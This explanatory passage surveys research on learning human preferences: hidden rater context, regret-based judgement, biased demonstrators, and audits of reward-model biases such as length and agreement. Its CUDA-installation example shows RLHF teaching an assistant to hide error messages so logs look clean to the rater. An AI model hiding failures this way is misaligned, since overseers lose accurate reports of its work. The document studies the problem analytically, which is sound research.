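Pooling people's answers can also hide how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

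Suppose that each of the richer 80% of students loses one unit of benefit by reading about the grant, and each of the other 20% gains 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units per student. If the gain were only 2 units, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4 units. The students would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that receives only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct, however, if hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, as it might if raters were merely inconsistent.

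The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, the 60% could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. The reward model would then have learned a preference for C over B that those raters do not have. Real raters may do something similar. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. It also cites a 2025 study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who found that raters had a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and differed in how they used it.

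Recording who made each choice and which criterion they used would remove some of this ambiguity. A developer could then fit separate scores for each group, but would still need to know how strongly each group cares to compare the groups' scores. Ratings on a common scale could provide this information, but only if people use the scale in the same way.

When nobody has recorded the context, developers can sometimes use a reward model to detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness pairs, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness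 pairs. When it was trained on both without labels to distinguish them, the figure fell to 53%. A low figure is a sign that raters disagree for some reason the text does not explain, but developers still have to find that reason.

Mixing the two criteria also caused practical problems. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of the range of scores cut this to 13% in the most successful version.

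### When raters do not see everything

Even a single rater with consistent wants can mislead a reward model by judging without all the facts, as when a simulated robotic hand won approval by only appearing to grasp an object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a rater forms beliefs about what happened from what they observed, then follows the Boltzmann rule using the expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looked to the rater rather than how good it was.

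In one example, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can skip a package called CUDA, or try to install it either normally or with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

Suppose a working installation is worth 5 to the rater, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. When the log does not mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and so values the log at 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2.

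| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.2 |
| Tries to install it and shows errors | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2 | 2 |
| Tries to install it and hides errors | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 2.4 |

Standard RLHF learns the values in the last column, so it teaches the assistant to hide errors. The rater wanted working software, but the reward model learned a preference for logs without errors. Hiding errors would stop increasing the assistant's reward only if the rater suspected a hidden failure more than half the time.

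The rater's belief may have been reasonable when training began. But once the assistant routinely hides errors, a log that doesn't mention CUDA is almost always the result of a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's policy would judge it correctly on average, but raters rarely know the policy.

Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the assistant installs the NumPy package, and the normal log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. A rater who suspects that the assistant did nothing will give an empty log a low rating. The assistant then learns to produce a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. A reward model would represent the rater's approval of that log as a preference for detail.

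Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if standard RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these problems relative to the optimal one. They assume that the same events always look the same to the rater.

Knowing what the rater believed sometimes removes the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, the rater's choices and beliefs together are enough to work out what the rater wants. In the CUDA example they aren't, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the choices reveal only their average value. An average of 5 could mean that both are worth 5, or that success with hidden errors is worth 105 and success with visible errors is worth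 −95. An assistant that learned the second set of values would still hide errors.

Lang and colleagues tested simulated raters in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. A method that used the rater's true beliefs found it in three versions, though one success was luck because the theory did not guarantee it. They also proved that when knowing the rater's beliefs is enough to determine what the rater wants, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But someone still has to find out what raters believe, and beliefs vary from person to person. Developers could instead give raters the full record for some comparisons, or let them question the assistant about what it did. Questioning works only if the assistant answers truthfully.

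### Judging decisions or results

Suppose a rater watches two short clips of a delivery van that loses one point for every step it takes. In one clip the van moves two steps towards its destination, and in the other it moves two steps away. The van loses two points in each clip, but most people would prefer the first.

The usual method for learning from such clips adds up the rewards within each one and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. It predicts that people are indifferent between the two vans. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret instead. Here regret measures the decisions in a clip rather than a whole policy:

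regret(clip) = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))

V\*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from situation s. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and then acting as well as possible. The van that moves towards its destination has a regret of 0. The other van has a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. If the difference in regret replaces the difference in total reward, the formula predicts that people choose the first van 98% of the time.

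A system can infer a false motive if it wrongly assumes that people choose between clips by adding up the rewards in each. In another pair of clips, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, and the other avoids a serious crash but scrapes the wall. People will probably prefer the second clip, although it contains the only damage. The system has to explain that choice by something in the clip, so it might conclude that people like scraping walls.

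Knox and colleagues studied how people judge behaviour by teaching them the rules and rewards of a delivery game and then asking them to compare clips. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the option the person chose. The regret model fit the choices better than the total-reward model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

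Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret reveals which policies are best, whereas choices based on total reward may not. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a gamble has equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. Someone who judges only results and makes no errors prefers winning to the safe action, and the safe action to losing. They would make the same choices if the prize were 9, although the gamble would no longer be worth taking. Someone who judges decisions would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even after a loss, and the safe action when it is 9.

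If people judge clips by total reward, adding 2 to the reward for every step does not change their choices between clips of equal length. But in a task that can end early, the best behaviour can change. A van that loses a point for each step until it arrives would gain a point instead, so it would do best never to arrive.

In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the same group studied what happens when people judge by regret but the system assumes they are adding up rewards. The system then learns a number for each action that is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. If it learns these numbers exactly, maximising them still leads to the best behaviour. But they are the true rewards with potential shaping added, so they can misrepresent what the person wants, as the commuter's reward for walking to the station did.

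Small errors in the learned numbers can change whether a system finishes its task. If circling earns a slightly positive total, the system will never finish, and if every circle earns a negative total, it will always try to finish. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations and found that treating the learned numbers as rewards changed performance in only 75. In 73 of those, this bias towards circling or finishing correctly predicted whether performance would improve or worsen.

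Chatbot training usually compares single replies, where both assumptions lead to the same algorithm. They differ in longer conversations. A rater may approve of a clarifying question because it is the best possible reply, even though it gives the user nothing yet. A system that considers only immediate reward may then infer that people enjoy answering questions.

### What raters expect to happen next

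The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is harder when the decisions concern a medical diagnosis than when they concern a delivery van. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that takes into account the value of the position a clip ends in but requires less knowledge from raters than the regret model does.

Raters may also disagree about what will happen after a clip ends. Whether a car approaching a narrow bridge is in a good position depends on whether an expert or a beginner is driving. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that learning goes wrong when a system treats such clips as if they came from an optimal driver. It proposes labelling each clip with the policy that produced it. The label identifies the driver, but a rater may still have imagined a different one.

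In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue and by what the writer could have done instead. When another model judged the answers, their method won 55% of comparisons, against 33% for a standard method that fits the chatbot directly to preferences. However, they trained on synthetic comparisons, and in separate mathematics tests they treated correct solutions as preferred to incorrect ones. The results suggest that the method is useful, but they are not evidence about how human raters think.

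Another option is to tell raters how to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the delivery game with the same rewards but changed how they asked for preferences. Showing people each clip's total reward or regret made their choices fit that measure better, but in practice developers don't know the rewards and so can't show them. Training people to use one of the measures also worked in the same game. In a new game, training in total reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not, possibly because it had tired people.

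Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards total reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly. Each version of the question had only nine participants.

Making people fit the assumed model did not always help the system learn what they wanted. After people were trained to judge by total reward in the original game, their choices fitted that model better, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of total reward. They suggest asking people to judge both results and decisions. In the case of a lottery, judging results shows that winning is better than losing, and judging decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

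## Experiments in which the demonstrator's true goals are known

In the delivery game, researchers could tell which learned reward functions were right because they had set the rewards themselves. Other researchers simulate the person as well. They choose the simulated person's goals and how its behaviour is suboptimal, then give a learning system a record of that behaviour. Since they know the true goals, they can count the system's mistakes.

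Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why real people can't easily serve as the demonstrators in these experiments. A bias might distort what volunteers say they wanted as well as what they do, and the experimenter would never find out. People also have several biases at once, and an experimenter can't assign them just one.

A simulated bias is only as realistic as the formula behind it. Simulation experiments can measure how badly a system goes wrong if people have a certain bias, but not how common that bias is.

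### Temptation and a closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues placed simulated agents in a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The agents could have false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically. One agent preferred the café, but the shortest route there passed a doughnut shop, and the agent gave in when it got close. Another agent with similar preferences foresaw the temptation and took a longer route.

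The researchers' system inferred preferences, beliefs and discounting together. If the noodle shop is closed and the agent may not know it, a second explanation for the long route is that the agent was going there for noodles. The system kept both explanations because the route alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

In another test, the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A system that allowed only for random error inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The system that allowed for temptation assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because random error is a poor explanation for a detour that avoids the doughnut shop.

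Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the group may have been evenly split. In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of its route. People who knew nothing about the agent more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences.

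These results show that people readily consider explanations that standard IRL leaves out, but not that those explanations are right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion.

### When a bias helps the observer

Chan and colleagues simulated a wider range of faults, including short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and a strong dislike of losses. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried a reward, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The system used up to 30 of the demonstrator's actions to assign each reward function a probability.

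When the system knew the person's bias exactly, every type of bias except dislike of losses led, at some strength, to better inferences about the person's goals than perfect rationality did. This is because a biased person's behaviour varies more with their goals than that of a perfectly rational person, who may act the same way across a range of goals.

In one example, there is a reward of 4 on the far side of a hole in the ice and a second, smaller reward nearby. A rational person goes round the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything. An observer who knows about the short-sightedness can therefore tell whether the smaller reward is worth anything, which they could not learn by watching the rational person.

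The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. The system typically gave the true reward function a probability of 0.50 after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, but only 0.25, no better than guessing, after watching one who planned seven.

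This advantage disappears if the system has the wrong model of the human. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a system that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and it often did worse than if it had not watched the human. With 64 equally likely reward functions, a system that learns nothing gives the true one a probability of 1/64, and the mistaken system typically gave it less. In the example with the hole, a short-sighted person may not plan far enough ahead to consider the larger reward. The mistaken system infers that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much.

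The system did not need a perfect model to avoid this. A model with the right type of bias but not the right strength often did better than the Boltzmann assumption, and so did a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness. These results agree with those from the Lunar Lander game, but seem to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin an inference. The likely explanation is that the proof relies on large shaping terms, which were absent from the 64 reward functions Chan and colleagues allowed.

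A demonstrator can also be mistaken about the task. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people who act on a slightly wrong version of the objective. The system learns that version, however many demonstrations it receives.

### Learning the bias from data

Correcting for the wrong bias can be as bad as not correcting at all, so a system could try to learn the bias from behaviour instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that can only explain mistakes by short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student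 could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some had no bias, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, avoided it, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. The system received 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network to learn how the demonstrator planned. The researchers then measured what share of the greatest possible reward an agent would get by acting on the inferred reward function.

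One study tested two ways around Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from how they plan. The first system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and used them to learn how the demonstrator planned. The second was given no rewards, and started with a planner that imitated a rational agent, which it then adjusted. On average, the systems obtained 90% and 86% of the possible reward, respectively. The same network obtained 80% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67% when it assumed perfect choices.

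Most of the damage came from ignoring random errors. The system that assumed perfect choices obtained between 83% and 88% for every demonstrator that made no random errors, whatever its bias, but 8.5% for a demonstrator whose only fault was random error. Systematic bias did little harm here because most demonstrators still ended up on the best square, and once the system has identified that square, an agent can go there and stay. Chan and colleagues found bias so harmful partly because they measured whether the system identified the whole reward function, and a system can get many of the rewards wrong while still identifying the best one.

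The neural network also introduced errors, which reduced the reward by more than learning the demonstrator's bias increased it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning, the system obtained 98% of the reward when it learned from a rational demonstrator and 96% when it learned from one that gave in to temptation.

Their appendix also compares how well each system predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the figures for the rational demonstrator:

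| How the system explained the behaviour | Actions predicted correctly | Possible reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Learned wants and planning together from scratch | 72% | 3% |
| Learned both, starting from a rational planner | 64% | 89% |
| Assumed near-perfect planning and calculated exactly | 26% | 98% |

The best predictor had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. It obtained the same 3% for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that it had learned something like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. Moving the walls did not reveal the mistake. The low score in the last row is partly an artefact, because a square often has several equally good moves and the system may choose a different one from the demonstrator.

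### Options the person did not have

Even with a good model of how people choose, a system can also be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew that the shopper had seen only one packet, it would infer none of these preferences.

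Freedman and colleagues tested how much harm such errors do in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best path from a limited set, and a robot inferred the reward function while assuming a different set. They measured regret against what the robot would have achieved if it had known the right set, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

| Was the best path open to the person? | The robot's error about the options | Mean regret |
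|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Left some out and added others | −0.001 |
| No | Added some | 0.23 |
| No | Left some out and added others | 2.06 |

When the person could take the best path, the robot's errors about which other paths were available were harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that this holds if the person would choose the same path from the true set as from the set the robot assumes, and if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel on average. Real errors are probably less balanced, because a robot that doesn't know which options a shopper noticed will more often assume too many than too few.

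The last row is different because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose a person can take only two paths, both long and mostly through lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the other bad path and assumes the alternatives were short and safe. It concludes that the person likes lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth. In one trial this led to a regret of 24.7, which, with 24 trials of each kind, accounts for about half of the mean in the last row. The median regret was 0 in every row, so errors of this kind are usually harmless but occasionally severe, and the mean is a poor summary of them.

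The sets in these trials were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tried a set with a plausible human cause. People tend to assume that a path towards a goal should end at the goal. In a fifth grid, the best path avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the simulated person didn't consider it and walked through lava instead. The robot assumed that the person had considered the safe path and rejected it, and its regret was 0.67.

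Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people have many options. This makes the worst case less likely, since the robot's set of options will usually include something worse than what the person chose. It would not help in the peanut case, where the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper never saw.

### Accurate predictions, wrong preferences

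In these experiments, the system failed because its assumptions about the person were wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a system can also fail when those assumptions are sound. Simulated raters used a known reward function to compare attempts at three robot tasks. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, and its inputs contained all the information it needed. The researchers then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward and checked how often it succeeded at the task.

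| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front. The raters cared about the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The reward model learned to give higher scores as the spoon's position minus the mouth's decreased, which matched the distance as long as the spoon stayed in front. Once the spoon passed the mouth, the difference became negative and kept falling, so the score kept rising. The robot learned to move the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head.

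A robot might also fail because it was poorly trained, so Tien and colleagues had each reward model score a robot trained on the true reward function. All three reward models gave this successful robot a lower score than the failing one. In the reaching task, the failing robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The reward model had correctly given folded arms low scores in the comparisons, but its training data contained nothing like the spinning.

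Irrelevant inputs were part of the cause. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of inputs, such as joint speeds, that had no bearing on the true reward. Errors in the raters' choices and missing information also worsened performance. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of behaviour throughout, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad behaviour. The simulated raters had no human biases, so results with real raters may be worse. However, the attempts came from adding random disturbances to an expert's behaviour, and more varied attempts might have included a spoon behind someone's head for the reward model to learn from.

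### What the person noticed

People simplify the world to act in it, and they can overlook things that an observer takes for granted. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine a pedestrian waiting in a cycle lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows might infer that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. The observer avoids this mistake by representing the situation in the same terms as the person, which Rane, Ho and colleagues call *concept alignment*.

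One experiment tested the idea with mazes made of square blocks. Some blocks had a notch, marked in a lighter blue, that a walker could pass through. Earlier experiments had found that some people notice such notches and others treat the whole block as a wall. The walkers in this experiment were simulated, so their goals were known. One walker preferred a pink goal but treated notched blocks as walls. In two of its three mazes, the pink goal could be reached only through a notch, so the walker went to a yellow goal instead.

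A standard IRL system, which assumed that the walker understood the maze, confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow. A system that inferred both the walker's understanding and its preferences correctly concluded that the walker preferred pink, and the single maze in which pink was within reach was enough for it to do so.

Rane and colleagues also showed the walks to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred.

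| The walker | Participants who got the preference right |
|---|---|
| Understood the notches, preferred pink | 99% |
| Understood the notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Did not understand them, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Did not understand them, preferred pink | 70% |

This is one of the few direct measurements of how often people misread a goal. The error rate was 1% or 2% when the walker's behaviour matched its wishes and 30% when a misunderstanding prevented this. The rate may be higher in everyday life, because the researchers also asked whether the walker realised it could pass through the notches, which drew attention to the possible misunderstanding. People's answers correlated with the second system's at 0.97 and with the standard system's at 0.76, but each correlation is based on only four kinds of walker.

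Attention can lapse during a demonstration too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. Standard IRL takes this variation as a sign that the teacher doesn't care about the laptop. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature of the task its own rationality parameter, so that the probability of a movement τ is

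P(τ) ∝ e^(Σ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. As with Ana and her tea, behaviour reveals only the product of θᵢ and βᵢ. If the product is near zero, the person may not care about the feature or may have been paying attention to the cup instead, and the demonstrations are the same in both cases. In the experiments, a robot that asked about the neglected features recovered the true reward function better than one that asked at random.

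### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

Researchers who study real players are less certain of the players' true goals. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that players plan indefinitely far ahead, but the new method assumes that they look a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation. In the crossing game, the options were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps.

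The change raised the share of actions predicted correctly on new episodes from 55% to 65% in the crossing game and from 63% to 72% in the motorway game. Plain imitation, which learns no reward function, did better still, with 69% and 79%.

The learned reward functions changed much less. Those from the old and new methods had an average correlation of 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the motorway game. Training the same method twice gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing game and 0.83 to 0.88 in the motorway game. Changing the assumption about foresight therefore altered the reward functions only slightly more than retraining did.

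This could mean that the standard method was roughly right about what the players wanted and wrong mainly about how they planned, or that both methods share an error. There was no certain answer to compare with, because players may have cared about things other than their score, such as finishing the session quickly. The new method does separate wants from actions in a believable way. Its reward function always favoured stepping forward over standing still, although people stood still more often in six of ten types of traffic situation. It treated the waiting as caution on the way to the other side.

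Kim and colleagues used questionnaires to check whether the inferred foresight measures something real about a person. Players whose inferred foresight varied less tended to report more anxiety (correlation −0.30). After the researchers allowed for players' scores in the game, the correlation shrank to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant, so this evidence is weak.

### Reading altruism from onions

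Oliveira, Li and colleagues argue in *Culturally-attuned AI* (*PLOS One*, 2025) that an AI system can learn a community's values by watching its members. They tested this with altruism, which they define as helping others even when doing so leaves the helper worse off.

Three hundred adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. A second cook worked in a neighbouring kitchen where the onions were further from the stove. Players could leave an onion for this cook on a shared counter, which left them less time to make their own soups. The players didn't know that the second cook was a program. It displayed a call for help whenever it walked past the counter empty-handed.

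In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues trained a separate IRL system on each group's behaviour. With the value of having onions in one's own pot set at 1, the learned value of the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the system trained on Latino players and 0.08 for the one trained on White players. The researchers then used these numbers in a new problem, in which a program decides whether to give money to a poorer program, and the program with the higher number gave more often.

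The IRL systems picked up a real difference in behaviour, but it is unclear whether that difference reflects altruism, because the study mostly can't rule out other reasons for leaving an onion on the counter.

Players received a flat payment of about $2 for ten minutes, however many soups they made. They lost points but no money when they gave away an onion, so sharing was no sacrifice for a player who didn't care about points. A player might also have shared because the other cook asked, because they hoped for an onion in return, or because they wanted to see what the counter did. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure players' beliefs or intentions.

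The systems could not represent most of these reasons. The researchers chose the 18 inputs by hand, and these described where the player stood and who had onions. None recorded the call for help, the score or the time left. If a player shared only in response to the call, the system would still have had to attribute the act to the value of someone having an onion. The same problem arises with the museum visitor's donation if the data omit the member of staff.

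The later rounds make it less plausible that how much players shared reflected a fixed value. In the second round, players worked in the harder kitchen, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared much more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The players who were helped may have been grateful, or they may have learned how useful an onion on the counter was. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first round.

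Even the link with culture is uncertain. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender as another influence on players' behaviour. Their measure also divides onions shared by soups delivered, so players who deliver fewer soups look more generous. Someone who shares one onion scores 0.5 after delivering two soups but 0.25 after delivering four.

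The donation problem could have provided a check, but no people took part in it. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether Latino and White participants differ in the way the programs did. They also cite a finding that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If describing a game differently changes how people play it, numbers learned from one cooking game may not carry over to other decisions. Removing the call for help, paying players for each soup or telling some players that their partner was a program would separate several possible reasons for the players' behaviour.

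### Error by type of mismatch

The experiments used different measures, so the figures below are comparable only within a row. Regret for the two errors about options is relative to a robot that knew the correct set of options.

| The system's mistake | Result with a better assumption | Result with the mistake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a demonstrator who made random errors for a perfect one | 91% of possible reward | 8.5% | Shah and colleagues |
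| Took giving in to temptation, combined with random error, for random error alone | 99% of possible reward | 77% | Shah and colleagues |
| Took short-sightedness for random error | Better than not watching | Often worse than not watching | Chan and colleagues |
| Added options when the best one was closed to the person | Regret 0 | Mean regret 0.23 | Freedman and colleagues |
| Added some options and left out others when the best one was closed to the person | Regret 0 | Mean regret 2.06, worst case 24.7 | Freedman and colleagues |
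| Assumed the walker understood the maze | Right goal | Wrong goal, with confidence | Rane and colleagues |
| Took a spurious feature for the raters' reason | 83–99% task success | 1–60% | Tien and colleagues |

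## Audits of reward models trained on human preferences

Tien and colleagues had a true reward function to compare their robots' learned rewards with. Auditors of reward models trained on real people's choices have none, so they check whether a property that should not matter, such as length, changes the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, including the one at the top of a public ranking, and found that length, hedging, agreement with the user and even the order of the options affected all five. Such a bias is not necessarily a misattributed motive, because the raters may have wanted the property or mistaken it for something they wanted.

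### Three kinds of audit

The simplest audit scores many answers with the reward model and checks whether, say, the longer ones score higher. A correlation doesn't show that length raises the score, because a reward model that responds only to quality will also score longer answers higher if they tend to be better.

Another method is to edit one property of an answer and score it again. If nothing else in the answer changes, any change in the score comes from that property. Formatting is the easiest property to change on its own. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared answers written in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists, with copies that had the same words but no markup. For most other properties, auditors ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and it often changes more than they asked for.

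Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to show how rewriting a text can mislead an audit of a reward model. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel or a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as though beginning with a vowel had lowered it by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o change the first letter back and compared the two rewritten versions, neither of which had typing errors. Both scored −5.6, so the first letter made no difference to this review's score.

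Rewriting twice works if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions and those changes add the same amount to the score in each version. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models of 2024, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. Length is still hard to test because a longer answer must contain something extra, so researchers can measure the effect of adding padding or detail, but not of length alone.

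A third kind of audit pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one written in a more attractive style. The auditor compares the reward model's scores for these pairs with its scores for pairs in matching styles to measure how much style matters. The comparison is also evidence that style causes the difference, provided that the restyling preserves the content.

Editing and style-conflict tests show what causes a reward model's score to change. They don't show what caused the raters' choices.

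### Length, and a correction that went too far

In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that the scores of reward models correlated strongly with answer length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that raters had chosen the longer answer in only 56% to 63% of the pairs in public datasets. Reward models trained on those choices favoured length strongly, although the raters had favoured it only mildly. Singhal and colleagues also trained chatbots with a reward that depended only on length, which reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF.

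Developers have since tried to remove the bias by selecting their training data more carefully. The makers of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, for instance, chose 26 million pairs of answers from a pool of 40 million. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on the language model DeBERTa.

The audit used school mathematics problems because their solutions are easy to check for correctness. Each problem came with a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct solution of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. The table also gives the correlation between score and length in a separate, broader set of answers.

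| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Correct solution scored higher, unpadded | Correct solution scored higher, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length, and padding the correct one raised its accuracy to 84%. In the four newer models, padding the correct solution lowered accuracy. The Allen Institute's model lost 25 percentage points, so it often scored a short wrong solution above a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training meant to remove the preference for long answers, which overcorrected.

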